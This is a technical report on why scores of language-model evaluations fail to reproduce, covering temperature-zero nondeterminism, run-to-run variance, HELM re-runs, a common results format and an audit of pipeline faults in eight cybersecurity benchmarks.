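Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but in some cases the setting has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that, according to the provider's documentation, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature without an error and ignores it. The paper also describes sending the model the same economics problem twice with the temperature at zero and getting the same correct answer through two different derivations. A log that records "temperature 0" for that model is misleading,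 because the setting was requested but not applied.

Outputs can vary even when a model applies the temperature setting. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time.

The cause is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model does an enormous number of such additions to score each possible next token.

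A hosted service groups requests from many users into batches, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can change the result, so two identical requests can produce slightly different token scores if the service is busier during one of them. Most of these differences have no effect. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the model generates the rest of its answer from that token.

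*GYROval* (2026) summarises a test of this explanation by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The company sent the same prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. It then changed the GPU routines so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, and got 1,000 identical replies. Settings that enforce identical output reduce the number of requests a server can handle by about 33%. *GYROval* found no hosted service that guarantees identical output.

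Running a model at temperature zero has a statistical drawback, even if every re-run gives the same answers. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at temperature 1 may always get it right at zero, and one that gets it right 40% of the time may always get it wrong. Evan Miller, whose argument *GYROval* also cites, gives an example in which this change triples the variance of the estimated score, from 1/12 to 1/4. Re-runs agree more closely, but the score depends more on which questions the test contains.

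### Running the model on one's own machine

Researchers who download a model's weights can control the server as well as the prompt. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sent identical requests twice to a hosted model at temperature 1, with the same seed (the number that starts a random sequence, so the same seed should give the same random choices). None of the four pairs of replies that they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched to the last bit. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have discarded the seed, so the experiment does not establish why the replies differed. It does give auditors a reason to ask providers to confirm that the server used the seed.

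Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran small open models at temperature zero with batch-independent arithmetic, much like Thinking Machines Lab's. They compared one model's results on 799 test questions with those of an earlier study that used the same kind of GPU, and the extracted answers and marks agreed on every question. On a different GPU, the text of 58% of another model's replies changed, although the study's verdicts did not. Researchers should therefore record the type of GPU, even when they control everything else.

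Models run locally can also give inconsistent results. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) describes a local model that was asked to write code while keeping a set of tests. In two of three conditions, it gave identical output in all 50 runs. In the third, the first request after the model loaded produced a long reply that kept all 73 tests, and every later request produced a shorter one that kept 34. Anthropic's hosted Claude Haiku 4.5 gave six different replies to 50 identical requests, but each kept the same number of tests. Differences in wording matter to an auditor only if they change the score, so the local model's variation was the more important here, even though its text varied less.

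Rerunning a test on a controlled server also reproduces any mistakes in the test. Xu and Chen had a result that held up on fresh questions, then found that their software had been sending the model the reference answer to each question as part of the conversation. Every run contained the same leak, so repeating the test could not reveal it. They caught it by inspecting the inputs and checking that each prompt had the expected number of tokens. They later deliberately introduced six kinds of defect into their pipeline, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could assess, a second run on new questions reproduced the distorted result.

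### Ten runs of one unchanged agent

A second team's score on a hosted model will rarely match the published one exactly, so an auditor needs to know how large a gap to accept. Angermeir and colleagues used a test that depends only on the spread of the new runs, so it can accept a large gap and reject a small one. In the study of security flaws, one precision score (the share of the model's warnings that were right) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so any published figure in that range would have passed. In the log-parsing study, a published score of 0.968 failed because the new range began at 0.971.

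The clearest data on ordinary variation between runs come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small computer games that an agent must work out without instructions. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when an agent finishes levels in few moves compared with people. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and revise their own scaffolds, or harnesses. They then evaluated one finished scaffold, built and used by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times on the same twenty games.

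The original study's score, from August 2026, was 53.56. The nine later scores, from September, were 46.86, 43.38, 48.21, 45.32, 55.37, 46.52, 49.23, 52.10 and 44.75. The mean of all ten is 48.53 and the standard deviation is 3.99. Lehmann and Vahdati checked that the code, settings and model name had stayed the same, but they could not rule out a change on OpenAI's side. The original score is 5.6 points above the mean of the later nine, a gap that chance easily explains. They also chose this agent after seeing its results, which showed a large improvement, so its original score is more likely than usual to have been a lucky one.

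Suppose a developer publishes one run of an agent and an auditor makes another. Each score has a standard deviation of 3.99 points, and the variances of independent scores add, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(3.99² + 3.99²), or 5.64 points. If the scores are roughly normal, 95% of gaps between honestly reported scores fall within 1.96 times that, or ±11.1 points. The ten runs fit this well, since only one of the 45 possible pairs has a larger gap (55.37 and 43.38).

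Averaging more runs narrows the tolerance. If the published score is the mean of *m* runs and the auditor's score is the mean of *k* runs, the standard deviation of the gap between them is 3.99 × √(1/*m* + 1/*k*).

| Runs behind the published score | Auditor's runs | Standard deviation of the gap | Tolerance at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.6 | ±11.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.4 | ±8.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.2 | ±8.2 |
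| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |

An auditor can do little to reduce the uncertainty in a score that rests on a single run. Even with unlimited re-runs, the tolerance would stay near ±7.8 points, because the published score still includes the random variation in the developer's run. To narrow the tolerance, the developer has to supply other runs.

These figures are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The true value for this agent could plausibly lie between about 2.7 and 7.3. An auditor who estimates the standard deviation from ten runs should use a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens every tolerance by about 15%. Other agents and benchmarks need their own estimates.

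A score inside the tolerance is weak support for the published score when the tolerance is wide. If a fault in the developer's pipeline added five points to every score, an auditor would notice it only about one time in seven when the developer and auditor each did one run, and about four times in five when each did ten. A developer could also run the agent ten times and publish the best result. Here that would be 55.37, and only one of the other nine runs is far enough below it to fall outside the tolerance. To detect this, the auditor would need evaluation logs for every run, including those the developer did not publish.

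At the recorded prices, one run of the twenty games with this agent cost roughly $160 in computing, or about $8 per game. Lehmann and Vahdati estimated that evaluating every scaffold in their study ten times would cost about $145,000, so they evaluated each one once.

An auditor who has scores for every game can estimate the variation in the average from a few runs, without paying for ten. Scores on single games varied far more than the average did, with a median standard deviation of 18.78 points. If twenty games each vary independently by that much, their average should have a standard deviation of 18.78 / √20, or 4.2 points, close to the 3.99 that Lehmann and Vahdati observed.

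For a test with right-or-wrong answers, an auditor can use the published score alone to set an upper limit on how much scores vary between runs by chance. In the first section's astronomy test, a score of 71% on 200 independent questions with one trial each can have a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points, so two single runs should agree within ±8.9 points. A larger gap needs an explanation other than chance. A smaller gap may also need one if the model's scores vary less than the upper limit.

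The size of an acceptable gap also depends on what the developer claims. All ten runs of the ARC-AGI-3 agent scored far above the 20.38 from its first scaffold, so the claim that revision improved the agent holds up in every run. A claim that the agent beats a rival by three points would not hold up in every run. An auditor should therefore write down the claim and the tolerance before re-running anything. If the gap is too large, re-scoring the stored answers is the cheapest next step.

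### A ranking that moved without new data

Evaluators usually publish a table that ranks several models from best to worst, and readers tend to remember the order. Sarkar audited one of his own tables, which ranked the eight models in his prompt-structure study from most to least consistent.

He first tested whether the ranking depended on his choice of prompts. In each of 10,000 rounds, he drew a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and re-ranked the models on it. The last-place model, gpt-oss:120b, stayed there in 99% of the usable rounds, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%, so the table was good evidence of which model was worst but not of which was best. The top model had completed only three prompts, against 22 for the runner-up.

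The ranking also depended on his unrecorded rule for choosing which session to use when he had measured a prompt in more than one. Using the earliest session instead of the one with the larger time budget changed the figures for four of the eight models and the positions of three, including minimax-m2.7, which rose from sixth to fourth. The models' answers were the same in both cases.

Sarkar wanted to know how many repeated calls it takes for an average to settle. His documentation defined "settled" as within 5% of the long-run average, but his code used a fixed margin of 0.05 units of structure, which was stricter because most prompts had between 5 and 18 units. Under the documented rule, 80 of 98 cases settled before the last call, and under the coded rule, 50 did. The rule also compared the final average with itself, so every case counted as settled by the last call.

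He withdrew one finding from an earlier version of the study, that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were inaccessible. His software recorded a connection failure whenever a reply took longer than 60 seconds. When he tried eleven models that the service still offered, one took 77.7 seconds to answer a single prompt. The time limit is the most likely cause of the original failures, but he could not confirm this because the service had since retired the original models.

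Only one of the seven claims and assumptions he examined held up strongly: that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model. His first check of the session rule was also wrong. He had replaced one row of the table instead of applying the other rule to all of it, and concluded that seven of the eight models were unaffected and that the headline figure moved by four points. When a script recalculated the whole table, the figure moved by 7.1 points.

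## Re-running the HELM benchmark results item by item

Sarkar could recalculate his ranking because he had kept the models' answers. Most published scores come without the answers, but HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an exception. In this public project, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs many models on the same benchmarks and releases its code, its prompts and the models' answers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran part of HELM and compared their scores with Stanford's item by item.

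### What HELM publishes

For each model and benchmark, HELM saves a folder with separate files for the settings, the prompts and replies, and the score for each item. An outsider can re-score the stored replies or generate new ones. According to Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, a user generates new replies by finding the configuration files for one version of a leaderboard, naming the models to test and running a script. The script caps each benchmark at 1,000 items.

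Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains why HELM uses simple, standardised prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and nearly every developer reports a score on it. Some developers, including Google for Gemini Ultra, had used non-standard prompting, so readers could not easily compare the scores.

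### One benchmark, three harnesses

Two teams can also ask the same questions in nearly the same words and report very different scores. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation harness.

The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators released, and HELM had its own version. Each put five solved examples before every question, and their prompts differed only in details such as an extra space or the word "Choices". They differed more in how they decided which option the model had chosen:

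- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. A model that would really have written some other word could still get the item right.
- HELM took the model's most probable next token from its whole vocabulary. If that was not the correct letter, the item counted as wrong.
- The EleutherAI harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

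Hugging Face ran eight models through all three. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the EleutherAI harness and fell behind Falcon-40B. The weakest models gained, so no fixed correction would convert one implementation's scores into another's. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running the whole leaderboard.

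The close match between HELM and the original code may be weaker evidence than it appears that the two implementations agree. A reader in the post's Hugging Face discussion thread quoted a comment from HELM's code repository that HELM evaluated only five of the MMLU subjects. If that applied here, the two scores, 63.6% and 63.7%, are averages over different sets of questions.

### Equal averages, different answers

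Two runs can have the same average on the same questions and still disagree about most of them. In this invented example, 1 means right and 0 means wrong:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Re-run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

An auditor who saw only the averages would report a perfect reproduction, but the runs agree only on items 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 40% of the test. Two unrelated models that each got a random 60% of items right would agree on 52% of items on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Something changed between these runs, and an auditor looking for the cause would start with items 4 to 9, where the runs disagree.

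If two runs agree on 95% of items, their average scores differ by at most five percentage points, because each item on which they disagree can change the gap by at most one item. However, runs with the same average can still disagree on most items, since two runs that both score 60% can agree on as few as 20% of them.

### A common format for evaluation results

Comparing two runs item by item is harder when they come from different harnesses, because each harness stores its results in its own way. Batzner and colleagues therefore built Every Eval Ever, a common file format for evaluation results and a public repository of results in that format. By May 2026 they had collected results in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is probably too high, because the project's list of its 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude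 3.5 Sonnet".

The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One evaluation script divides the model's total error by the number of tokens, another divides it by the number of words, and both then exponentiate the result. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives 5.47 by token and 8.79 by word. Someone who compared the two would wrongly conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

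A record in the common format describes one evaluation run of one model:

| Part of the record | What it holds | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Format version, a name for the run, the date someone created the record | Yes |
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether they were independent of the developer | Yes |
| Harness | Name and version | Yes |
| Model | Its identifier, and optionally the service or software that ran it | Yes |
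| Results | Benchmark, source of the items, metric, score | Yes |
| Date of the evaluation | When the model was tested | No |
| Generation settings | Temperature, maximum reply length and similar | No |
| Item-level file | Prompts, replies, correct answers, scores | No |

A valid record can omit the temperature, the prompts and all of the model's replies. The designers allowed this because stricter rules would have excluded most existing results. They are also somewhat inconsistent about the minimum, since their list of fields marks the harness as required, but in one of their worked examples the validation software accepts a record that does not name one and only issues a warning. Anyone who supplies an item-level file, however, must include the prompt, the correct answer, the extraction method and the score for each item.

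According to a record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, Arcadia Impact, an independent evaluator, ran Grok-2 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with version 0.3.87 of Inspect. The recorded accuracy is 0.03846, which is what one right answer in 26 would give. The record identifies the model as "grok/grok-2-1212", although the identifier should begin with the developer's name, which is xAI. The record still passes validation because the software checks that the required fields are present and of the right type, but cannot check that their values are true.

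The project supplies converters, programs that translate the logs of HELM, Inspect and the EleutherAI harness into its new format. Volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. The converters fill some gaps in the logs, which can change what a record means. If an item in an EleutherAI log has no numerical score, the converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong. If a HELM log has no dates for its requests, the converter uses the date of conversion as the date of the evaluation. An auditor who finds a surprising zero or date in a converted record should check the original log.

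Maintainers don't edit a record after accepting it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record that points to the old one, so earlier analyses still work. When two valid results conflict, as LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores do, the repository keeps both and shows which harness produced each. Berriche and colleagues published their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks in this format.

### Three models on fourteen benchmarks

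Batzner and colleagues re-ran three small models with downloadable weights: Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They tested each on fourteen HELM benchmarks in which the model gives a single reply to each prompt, for a total of 42 comparisons. They converted Stanford's official records and their own results to the common format.

They then matched official items to local ones by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the full text of the prompt and the correct answer. Identical text always gives the same hash, and changing even one space changes it. For each matching pair, they checked whether the scores were equal. Some benchmarks score each item by several metrics, so they counted each combination of item and metric separately.

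| Comparison | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity matching, all three models | No items in common | Changed row order in a data table |
| Synthetic reasoning, Pythia | Largest gap among the comparable results | Empty replies in the official run |
| WikiFact | Same score on 92.2% (Pythia), 92.0% (Vicuna) and 92.7% (Falcon) | Random sampling, and perhaps a different number of replies |
| Several others | Small disagreements, mostly for Pythia | Not established |

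The items matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. This 93% is the share of comparisons that were possible, regardless of the scores, so it isn't a success rate. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal replies, because two different wrong answers both score zero.

In the entity-matching task, a model reads two product listings and decides whether they describe the same product. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and picks 1,000 rows at random, using a fixed seed so that every run should pick the same ones. But the seed fixes only the positions of the rows. Suppose the table lists pairs of kettles, lamps, radios, phones and cameras, in that order, and the seed picks rows 2 and 5, which are the lamps and cameras. If newer software lists the same pairs in the order lamps, kettles, cameras, radios and phones, the same seed picks the kettles and phones.

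This happened because pandas, a Python library for handling tables, changed the order of rows between versions. HELM numbers items by position, so all 1,000 official item numbers also appeared in the local run, but none of the prompts matched. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by running HELM's code with software versions from the time of the official run, which recreated the official items, and with newer versions, which recreated the local ones. An auditor who matched items by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions and might have blamed the model for the differences. The average scores could easily have looked alike, because both sets of items were random samples from the same table.

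The synthetic reasoning benchmark gives a model some facts and rules in plain English and asks what follows from them. Pythia scored zero in the official run and low but above zero in the local re-run. HELM's settings ended each reply at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia's replies began with a line break, so the software cut them to nothing before scoring. HELM appears to have sent those requests to Together AI, a company that hosts models, whereas the re-run used Hugging Face's software locally. The official score of zero therefore came from a fault in the pipeline. The converted records showed only that the replies were empty, so the team had to go back to HELM's lower-level files and source code to find out why.

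In WikiFact, models complete statements of fact. Its settings specify five replies per item at temperature 1.0, so two runs will differ by chance. If every item has the same probability *p* of being marked right, two independent runs agree on average on a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the items. If some items are easier than others, average agreement is higher than the formula gives for the mean *p*, by twice the variance of *p* across items.

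The formula also shows that two unrelated models can reach 92% agreement on a very hard benchmark because both get most items wrong. It gives 50% agreement when *p* is 0.5, 82% when *p* is 0.1 and 92% when *p* is 0.04. Readers therefore need the scores to interpret an agreement rate.

Chance probably does not fully explain the difference between the official and local WikiFact results. The settings in the official files list five replies per item, but those files contain only one, while the local files contain all five. One HELM metric counts an item as right if any of the five replies is correct. If the model has a 5% chance of producing the right fact each time, five replies raise its chance of success to 23%. Batzner and colleagues point out the mismatch in the number of replies but still consider the results consistent with random sampling. Comparing the item-level scores could show whether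 chance is the only cause. If it were, the number of items that only the official run got right would be about the same as the number that only the local run got right. If the extra replies also contributed, the local run would have more of these items.

The team checked a sample of the remaining disagreements and found that the prompts matched and the answers had really changed. The cause could be the model file, the numerical precision, how the software splits text into tokens, or something else in the software that ran the model. The team could not tell from the records which it was.

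### Evaluation Cards

Few people who rely on a score will read item-level files. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and adds warnings. The website is based on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

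The website gives each score a full path in place of a bare benchmark name. A claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, for example, resolves to its accuracy on a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The site then checks four things:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agents, it also looks for the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.
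- **Completeness:** how many of 28 items of documentation the benchmark has.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or someone independent reported the score.
- **Comparability:** whether scores from different reporters or setups differ by more than 5%.

Researchers can see the missing fields and the differences in setup. Other readers get a plain summary, such as a statement that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. The site does not grade developers.

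Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed for reproducibility. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The project's live website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covers 134,652 combinations, 78% of which have at least one undisclosed setting. The share could be lower because records improved or because the site changed what it counts.

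Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported a metric, the results differed by more than the threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size. Two properly conducted runs of the 200-question astronomy test, for example, could differ by more than 5 points by chance alone.

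The reproducibility check can also pass a result that nobody could repeat, because it does not cover the seed, the hardware or the versions of supporting software. HELM's records for WikiFact and synthetic reasoning would both pass because they include the temperature and the maximum reply length, even though one official run stored a single reply instead of five and the other scored empty text. The check would also miss a row-order change like the one in the entity-matching task.

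### What the records depend on

In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders, said that "once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light". Discrepancies in HELM came to light because Stanford had published its prompts, replies and scores. They are harder to find in most of the repository, because about 71% of its results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research preprints, and a table in a paper usually gives only the average. The repository also omits the platform that ran the model, or marks it unknown, for 98% of all results.

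Volunteers decide what goes into the repository, and it reflects what they can easily collect. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested AI systems. Coverage is weaker for tests that involve images, human preferences or several agents working together. Developers can still withhold their settings, in which case the format can only mark them as missing.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in the repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the models, and they consider the low end unrealistic. The estimate leaves out agents, repeated trials and failed attempts. Their own re-run covered 42 comparisons, all with small open-weight models, so it is weak evidence of how well scores for large hosted models would hold up. They could trace the entity-matching fault because Stanford had kept the text of the old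 items and the old version of pandas could still be installed, whereas a score copied from a paper's results table comes with neither the items nor the software.

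## How settings changed scores on eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In a September 2026 audit, Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute deliberately changed pipelines to see how far the scores would move, whereas the HELM re-runs compared two runs of what should have been the same pipeline. The audit covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. It tested ten models: GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which run only on company servers; four general models with downloadable weights; and four that developers had trained further on security material.

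The tasks include answering multiple-choice questions, rating the severity of a software flaw and naming the group behind an attack. An auditor can check many of the answers against public catalogues of flaws and attack techniques. In *MEQA*, an earlier study, Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) had people and language models rate the quality of cybersecurity benchmarks. Berriche and colleagues ran the eight benchmarks, which exposes faults that someone reading them could easily miss.

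### A score as five nested steps

They write the score *S* of a model *m* on a benchmark as

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

The formula works from the inside out, and each step takes the output of the one before. Nine configuration fields, the settings an evaluator has to choose, belong to four of the five steps:

| Symbol | Step | What it does | Configuration fields |
|---|---|---|---|
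| *D* | Dataset | Supplies the questions and accepted answers | None |
| *P* | Prompt | Turns each question into the text the model receives | Prompt template, chat formatting |
| *I* | Inference | Sends the prompts to model *m* and collects its replies | Decoding, maximum reply length, stop sequences |
| *E* | Extraction and scoring | Finds the answer in each reply and marks it | Extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator policy |
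| *A* | Aggregation | Combines the marks into one number | Aggregation rule |

Chat formatting is the markers that a chat model expects around each message. Decoding covers temperature and similar settings. A stop sequence is text that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it. The denominator policy determines whether unreadable replies count towards the total.

A change to *P* or *I* calls for re-generation, and a change to *E* or *A* only for re-scoring.

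The team wanted to leave the test unchanged, so the dataset has no configuration field and the team's own harness keeps any errors in the answer keys. One RedSage-Bench question is about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the key has 60. To find such errors, the team flagged questions where at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. A model with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of these questions and found the key wrong in 238. That proportion is not an error rate for the benchmarks, because the team checked only suspicious questions.

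### Changing one field at a time

For each benchmark, Berriche and colleagues reconstructed the pipeline that its documentation describes and the one that its released code runs, then compared the two on all nine fields. Of the 72 settings compared, 28 matched. The documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the code on 8, so someone working from the documentation alone could not reproduce these 44 (61%). The number of gaps ranged from one in MMLU's computer security questions (MMLU-CS) to eight each in RedSage-Bench and SecBench. None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop sequences.

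When neither source specified a setting, the team chose one and recorded the choice as its own. Where possible, it then changed a single field, kept the other eight fixed and scored the same questions again. Any score difference beyond chance comes from that field.

This method can miss interactions between fields. CyberMetric's script sets no temperature, and the team ran it at temperature zero. Primus-Merged, a small security model, scored 17.2%. When the team changed only the decoding settings, to those in the CyberMetric paper, it scored 57.2%. But the prompt was also faulty. It told models to reply "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter, and at temperature zero Primus-Merged often continued the instruction instead of answering. With a repaired prompt, still at temperature zero, the model scored 86.0% in the team's harness. Most of the apparent decoding effect probably depended on the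 broken prompt.

Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but nine fields with two options each would give 512 pipelines per benchmark. Changing one field at a time would take ten, including the baseline. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) tested many prompts, question formats and decoding strategies on models with only two billion parameters, which took about 11,000 GPU hours. Computing the comparison measures from the results then took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

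The team could not isolate some faults, so it estimated their effects by comparing models. Foundation-Sec, another security model, scored 1.0% on CyberMetric because of the "X" in the prompt, while the median unaffected model scored 91.9%. The team reports the 90.9-point gap as the fault's effect, which assumes that Foundation-Sec is as good as the median model. Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% under the team's harness, so the prompt probably lowered its score by closer to 84 points.

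### A reply cut at the first line break

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer et al., 2026) introduced RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions on security knowledge, skills and tools. One way of running its released code lets the model write up to 100 tokens but stops the reply at the first line break. This works for a model that writes only "C". Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, with a line break before any answer. The server ended every reply at that line break, so the extraction rule had no text to search and the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks. A line break had emptied Pythia's replies in HELM in much the same way.

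Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and deleted the model's reasoning before looking for an answer. The score rose to 85.9%, with individual tasks ranging from 81.4% to 90.1%.

They describe this as a test of the stop sequence alone, but their list of settings shows that they also raised the token limit. Raising the limit alone would have changed nothing, because the line break would still have ended the reply. Removing the stop sequence alone might have left many replies cut off at 100 tokens. The 85.9 points therefore measure the combined effect of both changes.

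The fault probably did not affect the scores that Suryanto and colleagues published. They switched reasoning off in models that allow it, and two earlier Qwen models scored 81.9% and 85.4%. The fault appeared when someone else ran a newer reasoning model through the released code.

### Three marks for the same reply

RedSage-Bench's code also scores each written reply in three ways and doesn't specify which score is official. Exact match requires the reply to be only the correct letter, prefix match requires it to begin with that letter, and the third method searches the text for a letter. Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then keeps writing, so the same replies score 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match.

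Suryanto and colleagues give two accounts of how they scored chat models. Their main text describes prefix matching or a text search on written replies. Their appendix says that they compared the probabilities of the option letters, as the original MMLU code does. The audit includes three of the same models, which makes it possible to tell which account fits the published numbers:

| Model | Published score | Audit: most probable letter | Audit: prefix match | Audit: exact match |
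|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-8B-DPO | 84.1% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Primus-Merged | 73.9% | 73.8% | 80.0% | 0.3% |

The published column is the plain average of the five task scores, as in the audit. Every published score is within a point of the audit's letter-probability score and two to six points below its prefix-match score, so the appendix is almost certainly right. The audit is also a successful repetition by a second team, which could not have done it from the main text alone.

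### Two readable answers out of a thousand

In one CTI-Bench task, models match a description of a software flaw to its category in a public catalogue. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, replied to nearly all of the 1,000 questions, but the released extraction rule found a category number in only two replies, both correct.

Only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies were readable, and both were correct. The released code divides correct answers by readable answers, which gives a score of 100%. Dividing by all questions gives 0.2%, which is also a poor measure of the model. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% under the audit's harness, which changed the prompting and inference as well as the marking. The share of unreadable replies, 99.8%, is the most useful figure because it would have given readers reason to distrust both the 100% and the 0.2%.

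Primus-Nemotron, a larger security model, scored 100.0% or 9.4% on a task in the SECURE benchmark, depending on whether the scoring left out unreadable replies. SECURE came without scoring code, so Berriche and colleagues inferred from the published scores that the original scoring had left them out.

### The fifteen failure modes

The audit defines a failure mode as a recurring feature of a pipeline that can change scores without any change in the model. Berriche and colleagues found fifteen:

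| Step | Failure mode | Largest effect | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Nearly all questions test recall, or nearly all test analysis | Over 95% of one type | 5 of 8 benchmarks |
| Dataset | Wrong answer key | 238 of 998 checked questions | 7 of 8 benchmarks |
| Prompt | Placeholder such as "X" confuses the model | 90.9 points, estimated | 4 of 10 models |
| Prompt | Wording leads models to pick one option when several are right | 33.0% of such questions | 8 of 10 models |
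| Prompt | Template does not suit the model | 48 points, estimated | 1 of 10 models |
| Inference | Stop sequence cuts off the reply | 85.9 points | 1 of 10 models |
| Inference | Reply limit is too low for the service | 81 points | 1 of 10 models |
| Inference | Decoding differs from the paper | 40 points | 1 of 10 models |
| Extraction | Extraction rules disagree | 79.7 points | 8 of 10 models |
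| Extraction | Unreadable replies are missing from the total | 99.8 points | 3 of 8 benchmarks |
| Extraction | Similar tasks use opposite scales | 5 ranks | 10 of 10 models |
| Extraction | Prompting style moves the answer away from where the program looks | 40 points | 10 of 10 models |
| Aggregation | Letter probabilities and written answers differ | 40.9 points | 8 of 10 models |
| Aggregation | Similar tasks give credit differently | 70 points | 10 of 10 models |
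| Aggregation | Scores with different denominators appear side by side | 90.5 points | 2 of 8 benchmarks |

These are not fifteen independent faults. Gemma-4's two readable answers, for example, produce both the 99.8-point and the 90.5-point effect.

One pipeline choice can move a score by more than 80 points in the worst cases, but several of the largest changes affected a single model. On RedSage-Bench, the median gap was 1.3 points between exact and prefix matching, 2.8 points between letter probabilities and written answers, and 7 points between prompting styles. Changing the decoding settings on CyberMetric shifted the scores of eight of the ten models by three points or less, which could be chance. But the "X" in the CyberMetric prompt lowered the scores of the four models it affected by an estimated median of 81.3 points.

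Rare large failures still matter to someone choosing a model, because a table of scores does not show which model had one. SecEval's code limits replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluator saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D, and a few of the letters it found happened to match the answer key. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, then 81.4% after the team raised the limit.

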